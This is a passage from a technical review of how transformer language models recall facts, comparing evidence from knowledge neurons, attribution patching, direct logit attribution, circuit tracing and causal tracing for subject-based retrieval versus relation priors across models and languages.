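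All these neurons are at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so the method could not have found enrichment at the subject. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. The shared neurons are consistent with a relation prior, since they respond to more than one subject. The others might look up the specific answer or amplify an answer that attention has already brought to the blank.

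Dai and colleagues also removed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for a relation. For place of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers, but raised perplexity on other relations by only 1.1 percent. So some neurons at the answer position serve one relation across many subjects. The experiment doesn't show whether these neurons boost places in general or help select the birthplace, because removing them would raise perplexity in either case.

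High scores do not always identify neurons that help with a particular fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the same method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 prompts, even though the prompts had different answers, such as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", and that attention supplies the facts.

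That rise is odd, because a positive score means that switching off the neuron alone should lower the probability. Either the neurons interact when all 20 are off, or the score is wrong for some of them. Balogh's result covers one layer of a small model and doesn't show whether BERT's neurons behave the same way.

Later work has adapted the method to longer answers and to negative contributions. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) scores neurons on the summed log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens and keeps negative values, which mark neurons that make the answer less likely. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also summed scores over answer tokens, in GPT-J and Llama-2. Editing the highest-scoring parameters succeeded in many layers and in both attention and MLPs, so the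 scores did not identify a single storage location.

### The same fact in different words

Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases of a fact share its true knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each fact, they located neurons separately for every paraphrase and calculated the share that turned up for more than one:

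$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons located for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons located for any paraphrase}}$$

With Dai and colleagues' method, the reported group averages work out to about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in Llama-2 and 0.05 in Llama-3. In Llama-3, three location methods classed the same 77 percent of facts as inconsistent. That percentage depends on the researchers' cutoff, but the low averages do not.

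All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they could share the same instability, but an erasure test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues removed the weights of the neurons located for one prompt in Llama-3. For inconsistent facts, the erasure scored 0.34 on that prompt, where 1 would be complete success, but only 0.04 on its paraphrases. For consistent facts, it scored 0.28 on the prompt and 0.30 on its paraphrases. Removing the neurons for all paraphrases of an inconsistent fact raised the paraphrase score to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

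Chen and colleagues propose an alternative called query localization, in which the neurons depend on the query as well as the fact, and attention determines which of them respond. When they weakened attention to the positions in a query that receive the most attention, the neurons located for that query became less active, while neurons located for other paraphrases hardly changed. Selecting neurons in this way is different from reading one attribute out of the subject, and the experiment did not separate attention to the subject's name from attention to the relation.

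Paraphrases keep the subject, relation and answer the same, so the change in neurons here comes from the wording. A neuron located with "owned by" may therefore respond to that phrase, or just to a prompt ending in "by", and have little to do with ownership. Comparing "owned by" with "launched in" would then turn up different neurons even if the relation's meaning played no part. A fair comparison would use several wordings of each relation and check whether neurons differ more between relations than between paraphrases.

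When the name comes first in the prompt, its activations are the same for every paraphrase, so any difference in which neurons are active must arise at later tokens. The scores of neurons at the name can still differ between paraphrases, because later layers may use those neurons differently.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Gradient times activation compares a vector with zero, a state that ordinary prompts do not produce. Attribution patching takes its baseline from a second prompt instead, which makes it a fast approximation to swapping activations between prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the estimate for a component $n$ as

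$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n}\right|_{x}$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the other prompt, and $\mathcal L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the "Apple" logit. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Exact patching needs one run per component, or 2.7 billion runs for the neurons of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt.

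The second prompt can change only the subject or only the relation, so the method can compare how components respond to each. But it can miss important components, partly because the gradient can underestimate how much the relation changes which token a head attends to. Suppose a head at the final token divides its attention between "Music" and one other token, and the score for "Music" is 6 higher. The softmax gives "Music" a weight of 0.998, where the curve is almost flat. If a different relation changes the query so that the other token's score is 2 higher, the weight on "Music" falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.02.

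Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights with the swapped query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, on prompts about cities, it removed many of the false negatives among attention components.

Other false negatives occur when a component raises the answer directly but lowers it through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, and then averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

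In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that corrections made close to the patched component miss most of the error. If the patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the leading error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the slope changes with the activation and depends on the whole downstream network. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Estimating the missing term, in several steps for large changes, cut the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

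Averaging over many prompts may not remove these errors either. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that they are concentrated in a few components and recur across prompts for the same task, so it measures some components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the others. Gradient times activation uses the same linear approximation, with zero as the baseline, so the averaged scores for subject and relation tokens could contain similar systematic errors.

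## Splitting the answer's score between subject and relation

Gradient scores estimate how far the answer's logit would move if part of the network changed. Direct logit attribution splits the logit the model produced into amounts that add up to it. This is possible because the last vector at the final token is the sum of what the layers have added there, and the step from that vector to the logit is almost linear.

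### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the algebra. Within an attention sublayer, each head adds its own output to the residual stream. Implementations usually join the heads' outputs end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as letting each head write separately. With $N$ for the final position, $a_N^{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_N^{\ell}$ for the output of the MLP, the last vector is

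$$x_N^{L} = x_N^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_N^{\ell,h} + m_N^{\ell}\Big)$$

To get the logit of a token $o$, the model normalises this vector and takes its dot product with that token's output vector $u_o$. Normalisation divides by a number $\sigma$ that depends on the whole vector. If researchers hold $\sigma$ at its actual value, the rest is linear, and up to a constant

$$\text{logit}(o) = \frac{u_o \cdot x_N^{0}}{\sigma} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} \frac{u_o \cdot a_N^{\ell,h}}{\sigma} + \frac{u_o \cdot m_N^{\ell}}{\sigma}\Big)$$

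Each term is one component's direct contribution to the answer's logit. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so Chughtai and colleagues measure each contribution relative to its average over the vocabulary.

They also split each head's contribution by source token. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to:

$$a_N^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le N} A_{N,j}^{\ell,h}\; W_O^{\ell,h} W_V^{\ell,h}\, \hat x_j^{\,\ell-1}$$

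Here $A_{N,j}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from the final token to position $j$, $\hat x_j^{\,\ell-1}$ is the normalised vector at that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The dot product of the term for position $j$ with $u_o/\sigma$ is the amount the head adds to the answer's score by reading from that token. For "Beats Music is owned by", the amounts for "Beats" and "Music" add up to the subject's share of the head's contribution, and those for the remaining words add up to the relation's share.

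The split treats the attention weights as fixed. If a head attends to "Music" only when the prompt is about ownership, its whole contribution is still credited to the subject, even though the relation affected where the head attended. MLP outputs can't be split this way because an MLP combines everything at its position nonlinearly.

### Subject heads

Chughtai and colleagues applied the method to 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A typical prompt is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept prompts where the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first. For each prompt, they listed other words connected with the subject, such as "Rome", and other answers of the same type, such as "Greece".

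Chughtai and colleagues classified heads separately for each relation, using the average amount each head adds to the correct answer's logit. A subject head adds more than ten times as much from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. A relation head does the opposite, and a mixed head falls in between. They call these boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

A subject head's contribution can be seen by fixing its attention on the last subject token and listing the words whose scores it raises most. In this test, head 9 in layer 21 raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. Head 2 in layer 17 raised "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "USA" for Jordan.

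Because the question comes after the name, it can influence a subject head only by changing how much the head attends to the name. Chughtai and colleagues compared several subject heads on prompts with different questions about Jordan. The heads attended substantially to his name in every case, which is why "basketball" gets a boost even when the question is about his country. Head 2 in layer 17 attended to his name more when the question was about a country or city, as selection requires, but the researchers found only a few such cases, all involving countries.

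These heads support the subject route, since they read attributes from the subject. They do little to select among those attributes, whereas in the three-step account, attention extracts the attribute that matches the relation.

Later work gives selection a larger role. Niwa and colleagues measured how attention to the last subject token is spread across heads, then changed either the relation or the year in the prompt. Changing the relation redistributed this attention more than changing the year did, at every layer of all four models. The heads that responded most to the relation also causally supported the correct prediction. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Chughtai and colleagues examined the attention of a few heads on prompts about one person, whereas Niwa and colleagues compared whole layers. Redistribution also doesn't show how much of the answer's logit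 depends on it, and a head can attend more when the prompt asks for the relation it responds to, yet still activate when the prompt asks for another.

### Relation heads, MLPs and mixed heads

Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important relation head gave the largest boost to "games". It also boosted soccer, tennis, ballet and violin more than basketball, which ranked 31st. The head seems to respond to "plays" and boost things that people play.

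Two kinds of evidence suggest that these heads hardly depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues kept the relation fixed and changed the subject, the amount a head added to each candidate varied little. They then swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different subjects. If those outputs contained the specific answer, the swap should have hurt the prediction. For sports, it did not hurt the prediction on average. For countries, the answer's log-probability held up on average, but the gap between the logits of the two prompts' answers shrank slightly. These results are direct evidence for a relation prior, although the smaller gap for countries means that some dependence on the subject may remain.

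MLPs at the final token mostly do the same. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their summed output raised "Niger" most, then "Burk", the start of "Burkina Faso", while France was not in the top 50. The boosts again varied little between subjects. For some relations, however, the MLPs also had a subject-dependent effect through later layers, which the researchers did not explain. Some recall could therefore happen at the last token, and Yan and Jia found late MLPs that promoted specific answers.

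Mixed heads combine contributions from the subject and relation tokens. For the Eiffel Tower, head 22 in layer 23 added 1.23 to the logit of "French" and 1.18 to that of "France" from the subject tokens. Its largest contribution from the relation tokens was 0.42, to "France". The total was slightly higher for "France" (1.59) than for "French" (1.53).

### How the sum can be right when neither part is

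The same thing can happen across the whole network. Here is an example for "The Colosseum is in the country of", with invented contributions to four logits.

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Rome | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Spain | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| ancient | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The subject's scores alone rank "Rome" first and the relation's rank "Spain" first, but their sum ranks "Italy" first. If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give "Italy" 32 percent from the subject's scores, 39 percent from the relation's and 67 percent from the sum. Adding logits multiplies their exponentials, which the softmax normalises into probabilities, so a word that both sources support can overtake one that only one source supports strongly.

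Chughtai and colleagues call this additive recall. They speculate that combining several simple mechanisms is easier for networks than carrying out one long chain of steps. They also suggest that such mechanisms, which work only from subject to answer, partly explain the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to complete "B is A".

The model's ranking for the Colosseum prompt fits this account, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Cleanly selecting the country would not explain why "Albania" ranks so high. "Rome" is weaker evidence, because a representation of Italy might raise its rank anyway. The pattern is less visible elsewhere. For England's capital, the highest-ranked wrong city on the researchers' list was 36th.

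### How much each part contributes

Chughtai and colleagues measured importance in three ways. They counted which types of head appeared among the ten with the largest direct contributions to each prompt. They calculated each part's share of the answer's logit, leaving out several components that lower that logit. They also removed each part's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effect on later layers intact, so later layers could not compensate.

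| Part of the network | Share of the top ten heads | Share of the answer's logit | Rise in loss without its direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 37% | 18% | 17–250% |
| Relation heads | 33% | 24% | 11–710% |
| Mixed heads | 30% | 27% | 69–375% |
| MLPs | – | 30% | 105–714% |

The ranges cover eight relations. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the answer's probability. For the countries of landmarks, removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, so the answer's typical probability fell from 60 to 2 percent. For the main nutrient in a food, the same removal lowered that probability only from about 20 to 17 percent.

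Relation heads and MLPs together supply 54 percent of the logit, but that share doesn't measure how much the relation helps to identify the answer. A boost shared by Italy, Spain and Albania raises Italy's logit without helping the model choose between them. It helps the model prefer "Italy" to "Rome" or "ancient", but the subject has to provide most of what separates Italy from other countries.

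### Subject information in the relation tokens

The relation tokens follow the subject and can attend to it, so information in a contribution from "country" may come from the Colosseum tokens. The final token, "of", also counts as a relation token. In Agarwal's swap experiments, the state at the final token began to carry over the other prompt's specific answer in later layers. A late head could therefore pick up "Italy" from "of", and the split would count it toward the relation.

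To test for such leakage in mixed heads, Chughtai and colleagues stopped all relation tokens except the last from attending to the subject. They checked where the correct answer ranked among the words that each head promoted from the relation tokens. Its rank fell in 11 of 18 combinations of head and prompt, rose in three and stayed the same in four. For the Colosseum, one head's ranking of "Italy" fell from first to 78th. The average fall was 167 places, but only 9 when one extreme case is excluded. Some leakage may have remained because the last relation token could still attend to the subject.

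The separation between heads was weaker in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, where one head attended only to the relation tokens but still raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the same sports for every player. The specific answer had therefore depended on information from the name that reached the head through a word such as "sport". The block doesn't show whether that word received the sport itself or received the name and helped later layers look up the sport. In either case, the head's contribution combines a relation prior with specific information about the subject, even though the head counts as a relation head by the ratio.

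The evidence also comes from a narrow set of facts. Each relation had only 6 to 15 subjects, and the researchers mostly chose answers from clear categories, such as sports and countries, because these are easier to analyse. They found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia model, but tested only two relations in these models.

### Direct and indirect effects

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes at the final token. Early MLPs at "Colosseum" therefore get none of the score, even if they supplied the attribute that a subject head later reads. The subject head could also supply part of the association. The method shows which token a head read from, but not whether the answer was already present at that token.

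A direct contribution can also be illusory if later layers erase it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in a four-layer model, where six heads in a later layer together removed about 91 percent of what an early head had written. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top", but it appeared to do so just as strongly when given unrelated text, so it was not responding to the cupboard. Janiak, Rager and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts with different answers and adding activation patching. Chughtai and colleagues did both for relation heads, which makes the relation prior one of their better-supported findings.

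### Tracing longer paths through features

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have followed paths through the intermediate layers as well. Their *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents preliminary results on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in an 18-layer model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to find the feature at "Jordan" in layer 9 that most favoured "basketball" over "golf". This feature also responds to words such as "layup" and "point guard". Many heads in later layers convert it into a boost for "basketball", and the same heads convert a baseball feature into a boost for words about baseball.

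This supports the subject route more specifically than a restored vector can, because the feature represents the sport, not just the name, and is already present at the subject. But the analysis compares two sports, which by design cancels any boost that sports share, so it provides no evidence about a relation prior.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, returned to the same prompt with a method that covers both. They replaced the MLPs with a trained substitute whose features are rarely active, which makes the features easier to interpret. They then fixed the attention weights and normalisation at their values for the prompt, so that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, just as the logit is a sum of contributions from components. Tracing these sums back from the answer produces an attribution graph, which includes the indirect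 paths that direct logit attribution leaves out.

The 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65 percent probability, and the graph contains two main paths. The first, a relation prior, runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise sports in general, including football. The second, the subject route, runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". The simple picture of added boosts leaves out this suppression of a competing answer.

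To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other group. They take this to confirm that the paths run in parallel. But part of this result follows from word order, because suppressing features at "sport" cannot change features at the earlier "Jordan". Only the effect of suppressing the Jordan features on the sport features tests whether the paths are separate.

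The method also cannot show selection through attention because it fixes the attention weights. The graph includes what a head moves from "Jordan" but not why the head attends there. The researchers kept attention fixed in their interventions too. A graph with two parallel paths is therefore compatible with the results of Niwa and colleagues, in which the relation changes how heads read the subject. Run on its own, the substitute predicts the same next token as the original model in only about half of the test cases. The graphs for single prompts make up the difference with error terms, which have no interpretation.

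### Where the signal for the relation comes from

Selection and a relation prior both require information about the relation at the final token. To study where that information comes from, Popovič and Färber applied the split by source token to their probe, a classifier that predicts the relation from the heads' outputs just before the model writes the object.

With five examples of each of five relations, the probe chose the right relation about 90 percent of the time in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the probe could use only what the heads had read from the last subject token, so much of the usable signal came from other tokens. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. In a harder test with 16 relations, performance varied widely by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score for precision and recall was 99 percent for "constellation"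 but 40 percent for "part of".

Popovič and Färber then compared each token's contribution to the probe's decision with how characteristic the word was of the relation. A word was characteristic if it was frequent in the relation's examples and rare in those of other relations. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115, and 5 to 8 percent of the probe's errors showed strong alignment with characteristic words. So the probe did not mainly rely on these words.

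This does not show that relation words matter little to the model, because the words characteristic of a relation are not always the words that express it. For the relation "crosses", "bridge" is characteristic although it describes the subject, while a common word such as "of" can express a relation without being characteristic of it. The probe also identifies the relation, not the object, so its success is compatible with both selection and a relation prior and is not evidence for last-token recall.

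Even the 65 percent from the last subject token is ambiguous. The kind of subject may reveal the relation, or different relations may make attention heads read the subject differently, as selection predicts. Because the blanked-out passage comes first in the prompts, the last subject token can also attend to the relation words and may itself pass on the relation.

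## How the balance differs between questions, languages and models

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may only be responding to a Swedish-sounding name. Most experiments on factual recall average over prompts that the model answers correctly, so they combine the two cases. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, then ran causal tracing and attention knockout on each group.

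### Exact recall, heuristics and guesses

The PRISM datasets, first released in 2024, cover GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters). A prediction counts as exact recall if it is correct, ranks in the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, concerns a subject with a popular Wikipedia page and shows no sign of a shortcut. One example is "Singapore" for "Thomas Ong is a citizen of".

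Heuristic predictions are just as stable, but the researchers invented the subjects, so the model cannot have learned anything about them. GPT-2 XL gives "Ukraine" for "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of", apparently because of the name. It gives "Canada" for "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of", and "Canada" also ranks highly when the subject is only "He" or "She". A guess has the right type but appears for only one paraphrase. For example, the model gives "Russia" as the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin. The fourth group contains ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact.

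In GPT-2 XL, the groups gave very different results. The losses below are relative falls in the predicted token's probability.

| Kind of prediction | Loss from blocking the subject | Loss from blocking other tokens | Where restoring MLPs helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% | Middle layers, last subject token |
| Heuristic | Almost none | 20% | No clear site |
| Guess | 40% | 50% | Late layers, final token |
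| Generic text | 7% | 50% | Late layers, final token |

Tracing in the two Llama models supported the same conclusions. For heuristic predictions, vocabulary projection points to the MLPs at the final token, where the predicted word often ranked first.

The subject route predicts a strong effect at the subject, and only exact recall shows it. The late effect for guesses resembles a relation prior but probably also depends on the subject, because tracing with noise on the subject cannot detect a boost that comes from the relation words alone. The final-token MLPs seem to use something about the subject, perhaps the language its name suggests.

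Relation priors are easier to see when the heuristic group is split by type of shortcut. Blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of predictions that the wording alone favours and slightly lowered the probability of predictions based on the sound of a name. It is odd that the drop was so small, since the name is the only source of "Ukraine" in the prompt. The information may already have reached the words after the name, but Saynova and colleagues do not explain why the effect is small.

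Two features of the datasets exaggerate the contrast. A prediction counts as exact recall only if it is not among the model's ten most likely answers when a generic word such as "He" replaces the subject. This rule excludes the facts for which a relation prior helps most, so the 15 percent loss probably understates how much the relation contributes to a typical correct answer. The main tracing results also use only the most confident predictions of each kind. The final token had larger effects among the least confident predictions, so confidence may explain some of the difference between recall and guessing.

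### How mixing distorts the averages

The 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Geva and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL mix exact recall with other ways of reaching the answer. Saynova and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in 510 of them. About 365, including some of those 510, concern obscure subjects that the model is unlikely to have memorised. Only about 478 look like exact recall. Some of those may be lucky guesses, because guesses can be detected only by comparing answers across paraphrases, and CounterFact has one prompt per fact.

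Knockout experiments that mix exact recall with other cases make the relation look more important to exact recall than it is. Geva and colleagues measured a loss of up to 45 percent for non-subject tokens, three times the loss for exact recall in PRISM.

In causal tracing, mixing has the opposite effect on guesses, because confident predictions dominate an average in percentage points. Suppose noise on the subject cuts the probability of a recalled answer from 60 percent to zero, and restoring MLPs at the subject brings back 30 points. Suppose also that the noise cuts the probability of a guess from 4 percent to zero, and restoring MLPs at the final token brings back 2 points. Each restoration recovers half of the lost probability, but the averages over the two prompts are 15 points for the subject and 1 point for the final token. A reader would conclude that the final token hardly matters,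 which is false for the guess.

Dividing each effect by the damage corrects this imbalance but doesn't separate the groups. Saynova and colleagues normalised the effects this way and averaged them over about equal numbers of recalled, heuristic and guessed predictions. The average still peaked at the middle MLPs of the last subject token, although two thirds of the prompts came from groups that show no such peak on their own.

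For some prompts, the predicted answer depends little on the subject. In 22 of the CounterFact prompts, adding noise to the subject made the predicted answer more likely, and in 18 of these the wording alone favoured that answer. For prompts ending in "is affiliated with the religion of", the prediction was always "Islam".

A model can also rely heavily on the subject when its answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers by how much the model's output changes when later tokens cannot attend to the subject. For many wrong answers, the output changes more than it does for the average correct answer. A model can therefore draw a false association from the subject by much the same path as a fact.

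### Relations with few or many answers

The relation itself also affects how a model reaches an answer. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested how often a simple formula could stand in for everything that happens between the subject's vector and the answer:

$$F(\mathbf s, r) \approx \beta J_r\,\mathbf s + b_r$$

Here $\mathbf s$ is the vector at the last subject token, and $F$ is the model's computation for relation $r$. The matrix $J_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are averages over five example subjects, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The term $J_r\,\mathbf s$ extracts information from the subject's vector, as in selection, while $b_r$ is the same for every subject, like a relation prior. The formula describes the model's overall behaviour but does not show that separate components compute the two terms.

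It reproduced more than half the answers for 11 of 26 factual relations in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and for 10 in Mamba, an attention-free model of the same size. It failed for relations with many different possible answers. Popovič and Färber found that the range of possible answers also predicts how well their probe recognises a relation and how much the relevant signals concentrate in single attention heads.

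*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that when a model invents an answer, the answer is more often of the right type if a formula of this kind fits the relation well. The constant $b_r$ may explain this, because it would favour answers of the right type, such as languages, even when the subject's vector contains no useful information.

### Facts that depend on a year

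Niwa and colleagues also compared relations, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In all four models they tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1), information about the year reached the prediction by two routes. It passed to the subject tokens in early to middle layers, and to the final token from the middle layers onward. The researchers call the second the direct route. Blocking this information from passing to the remaining relation words had little effect.

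Both routes carry the year, so the direct route is not a relation route. Separately, on the route through the subject, changing the relation changes which attention heads read the subject's state.

To test whether this change in attention affects the answer, the researchers chose the 10 percent of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation. They removed only what those heads carry from the last subject token to the final token, using prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. The model's top prediction changed in 52 to 67 percent of cases. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads of similar strength changed it in 8 to 12 percent of cases, and doing so to heads that respond to the year changed it in 2 to 5 percent. This is some of the strongest evidence for selection, because it shows that the heads that respond to the relation affect the answer through what they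 carry from the subject.

The direct route's effect depends mostly on the final-token MLPs. Niwa and colleagues took the signal that the final token reads from one year and added it to a run with another year. This recovered 37 to 49 percent of the difference in preference between the two years' answers, but at most about 1 percent when they froze the final-token MLPs. These MLPs might look up "Juventus" from the name and the year, which would be last-token recall, or they might use the year to select among clubs already read from Ronaldo's name. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

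The researchers then controlled which tokens could read the year. They measured the gain in the correct answer's logit over that of an answer for another year, compared with a run in which no token could read it. Write $G_S$ for the gain when only the subject can read the year, $G_L$ when only the final token can, and $G_{both}$ when both can. The gains nearly add up:

$$G_S + G_L \approx G_{both} \qquad\qquad \text{subject route's share} = \frac{G_S}{G_S+G_L}$$

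The sum was within 5 percent of $G_{both}$ in three models and 7 percent below it in the fourth. Together, the two routes supplied 69 to 90 percent of the gain in the unmodified model. Both routes helped in 73 to 82 percent of the cases where at least one did, or in 42 to 66 percent under stricter thresholds.

Weakening the subject route did not strengthen the direct one. When Niwa and colleagues removed the year from the subject's states, the recovery they attribute to the direct route rose, but it rose by the same amount when they added no year signal at the final token, so the rise did not come from that route. After they subtracted the rise measured without the signal, the remaining change was indistinguishable from zero in all four models. They did not test whether weakening the direct route strengthens the subject route.

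The balance between the routes depends on the relation.

| Relation | Subject route's share of the year's effect |
|---|---|
| Position held | 64–75% |
| Employer | About 50% |
| Member of sports team | 20–46% |
| Owned by (three models) | 14–34% |

Within each model, the share was 0.29 to 0.44 higher for positions held than for sports teams. Swapping the subject's state and injecting the year signal gave the same ordering. The ranking of individual facts by how much they rely on the subject was also broadly similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82. But the relations differ in wording as well as meaning, so the difference between phrases such as "held the position of" and "played for" may account for part of the gap.

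The low share for "owned by" means that when ownership changes over time, most of the year's influence bypasses the subject. It does not mean that the answer to "Beats Music is owned by" comes from the relation words. Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that put the year first, where the subject tokens can attend to it.

### Model families: position and component

Models can differ in which components they use to retrieve a fact and at which token they retrieve it. Only the difference in token bears directly on the choice between subject and relation tokens. The table combines earlier results for GPT-2 XL with causal tracing from three studies. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied Mamba, which passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention and has no separate MLPs.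 Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested the multilingual models EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5.

| Model | Token with the early effect | Components there | Components at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Last subject token | MLPs | Mainly attention |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Last subject token | Early attention and MLPs | – |
| Mamba-2.8b | Last subject token | No dedicated component | State-space module and output matrix |
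| EuroLLM-9B | Last subject token | MLPs | Attention and MLPs |
| XGLM-7.5B | None clear | – | Attention and MLPs |
| mT5-XL | Last subject token, and slightly less the first | MLPs | Attention and MLPs |

The position is mostly stable, while the components vary.

The result for Qwen is less settled than the table suggests. Restoring early attention at the last subject token had a large effect, but a second test showed a much smaller role for attention. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector while keeping one component at its corrupted values in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the MLPs corrupted removed 84 percent of the recovery, compared with only 8 percent for attention. Attention mattered more in GPT-2 XL, where keeping it corrupted removed 31 percent.

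Choe and colleagues argue that information can flow around a corrupted attention layer, so they also set attention outputs to zero across five layers. In Qwen, this sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top tokens. That count measures how rich the subject's representation is, not whether the model still answers correctly. Together, the tests support a role for early attention alongside the MLPs, but not in place of them.

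The difference only partly follows model family. GPT-2 Large also showed early attention effects, and in Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing early attention clearly reduced the number of related words. DeepSeek models trained from Qwen mostly resemble Qwen, and the one trained from Llama resembles Llama. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern.

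One of their tests did find a shift in position when the subject was a single token. The relation token straight after the subject then had a larger effect in all the models tested. The noise was still on the subject, so the relation token must have been carrying information from it. A relation token can therefore have an effect in tracing even when the relation supplies none of the answer.

In Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the subject with another one, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, instead of adding noise. Restoring a state helped mainly at the last subject token up to about layer 46, and at the final token after that. They then blocked information from leaving chosen tokens. Blocking non-subject tokens in early to middle layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 50 percent. Blocking the subject reduced it in the earliest layers, where the model assembles the name,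 and again in layers 43 to 48. These blocks cut a token off from everything after it, so they cannot isolate what reaches the final token directly. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocks information flowing to the final token in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Blocking the flow from the subject in later middle layers caused a marked drop in all three.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right produces this pattern whatever the architecture, because a model cannot recognise the subject until the end of its name. Models that read in both directions partly test this suggestion. In mT5, whose encoder has access to the whole input, the early effect extends across all encoder layers and reaches the first subject token. Park and Jo found a weaker and more spread-out effect in diffusion models. Both results fit the suggestion, but XGLM does not,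 because it reads from left to right and shows no clear early site.

### Recall in other languages

Within one model, the component that produces the answer at the final token can differ between languages. Fierro and colleagues found that in XGLM and EuroLLM, attention produced most answers in English, as in GPT-2 XL, but in most other languages MLPs often produced the answer before attention did. Like other late MLP effects, this could be last-token recall or amplification. Knockout experiments also gave less support to the idea that the relation arrives first, because non-subject tokens mattered throughout the layers, and their effect had a second, later peak in EuroLLM and mT5.

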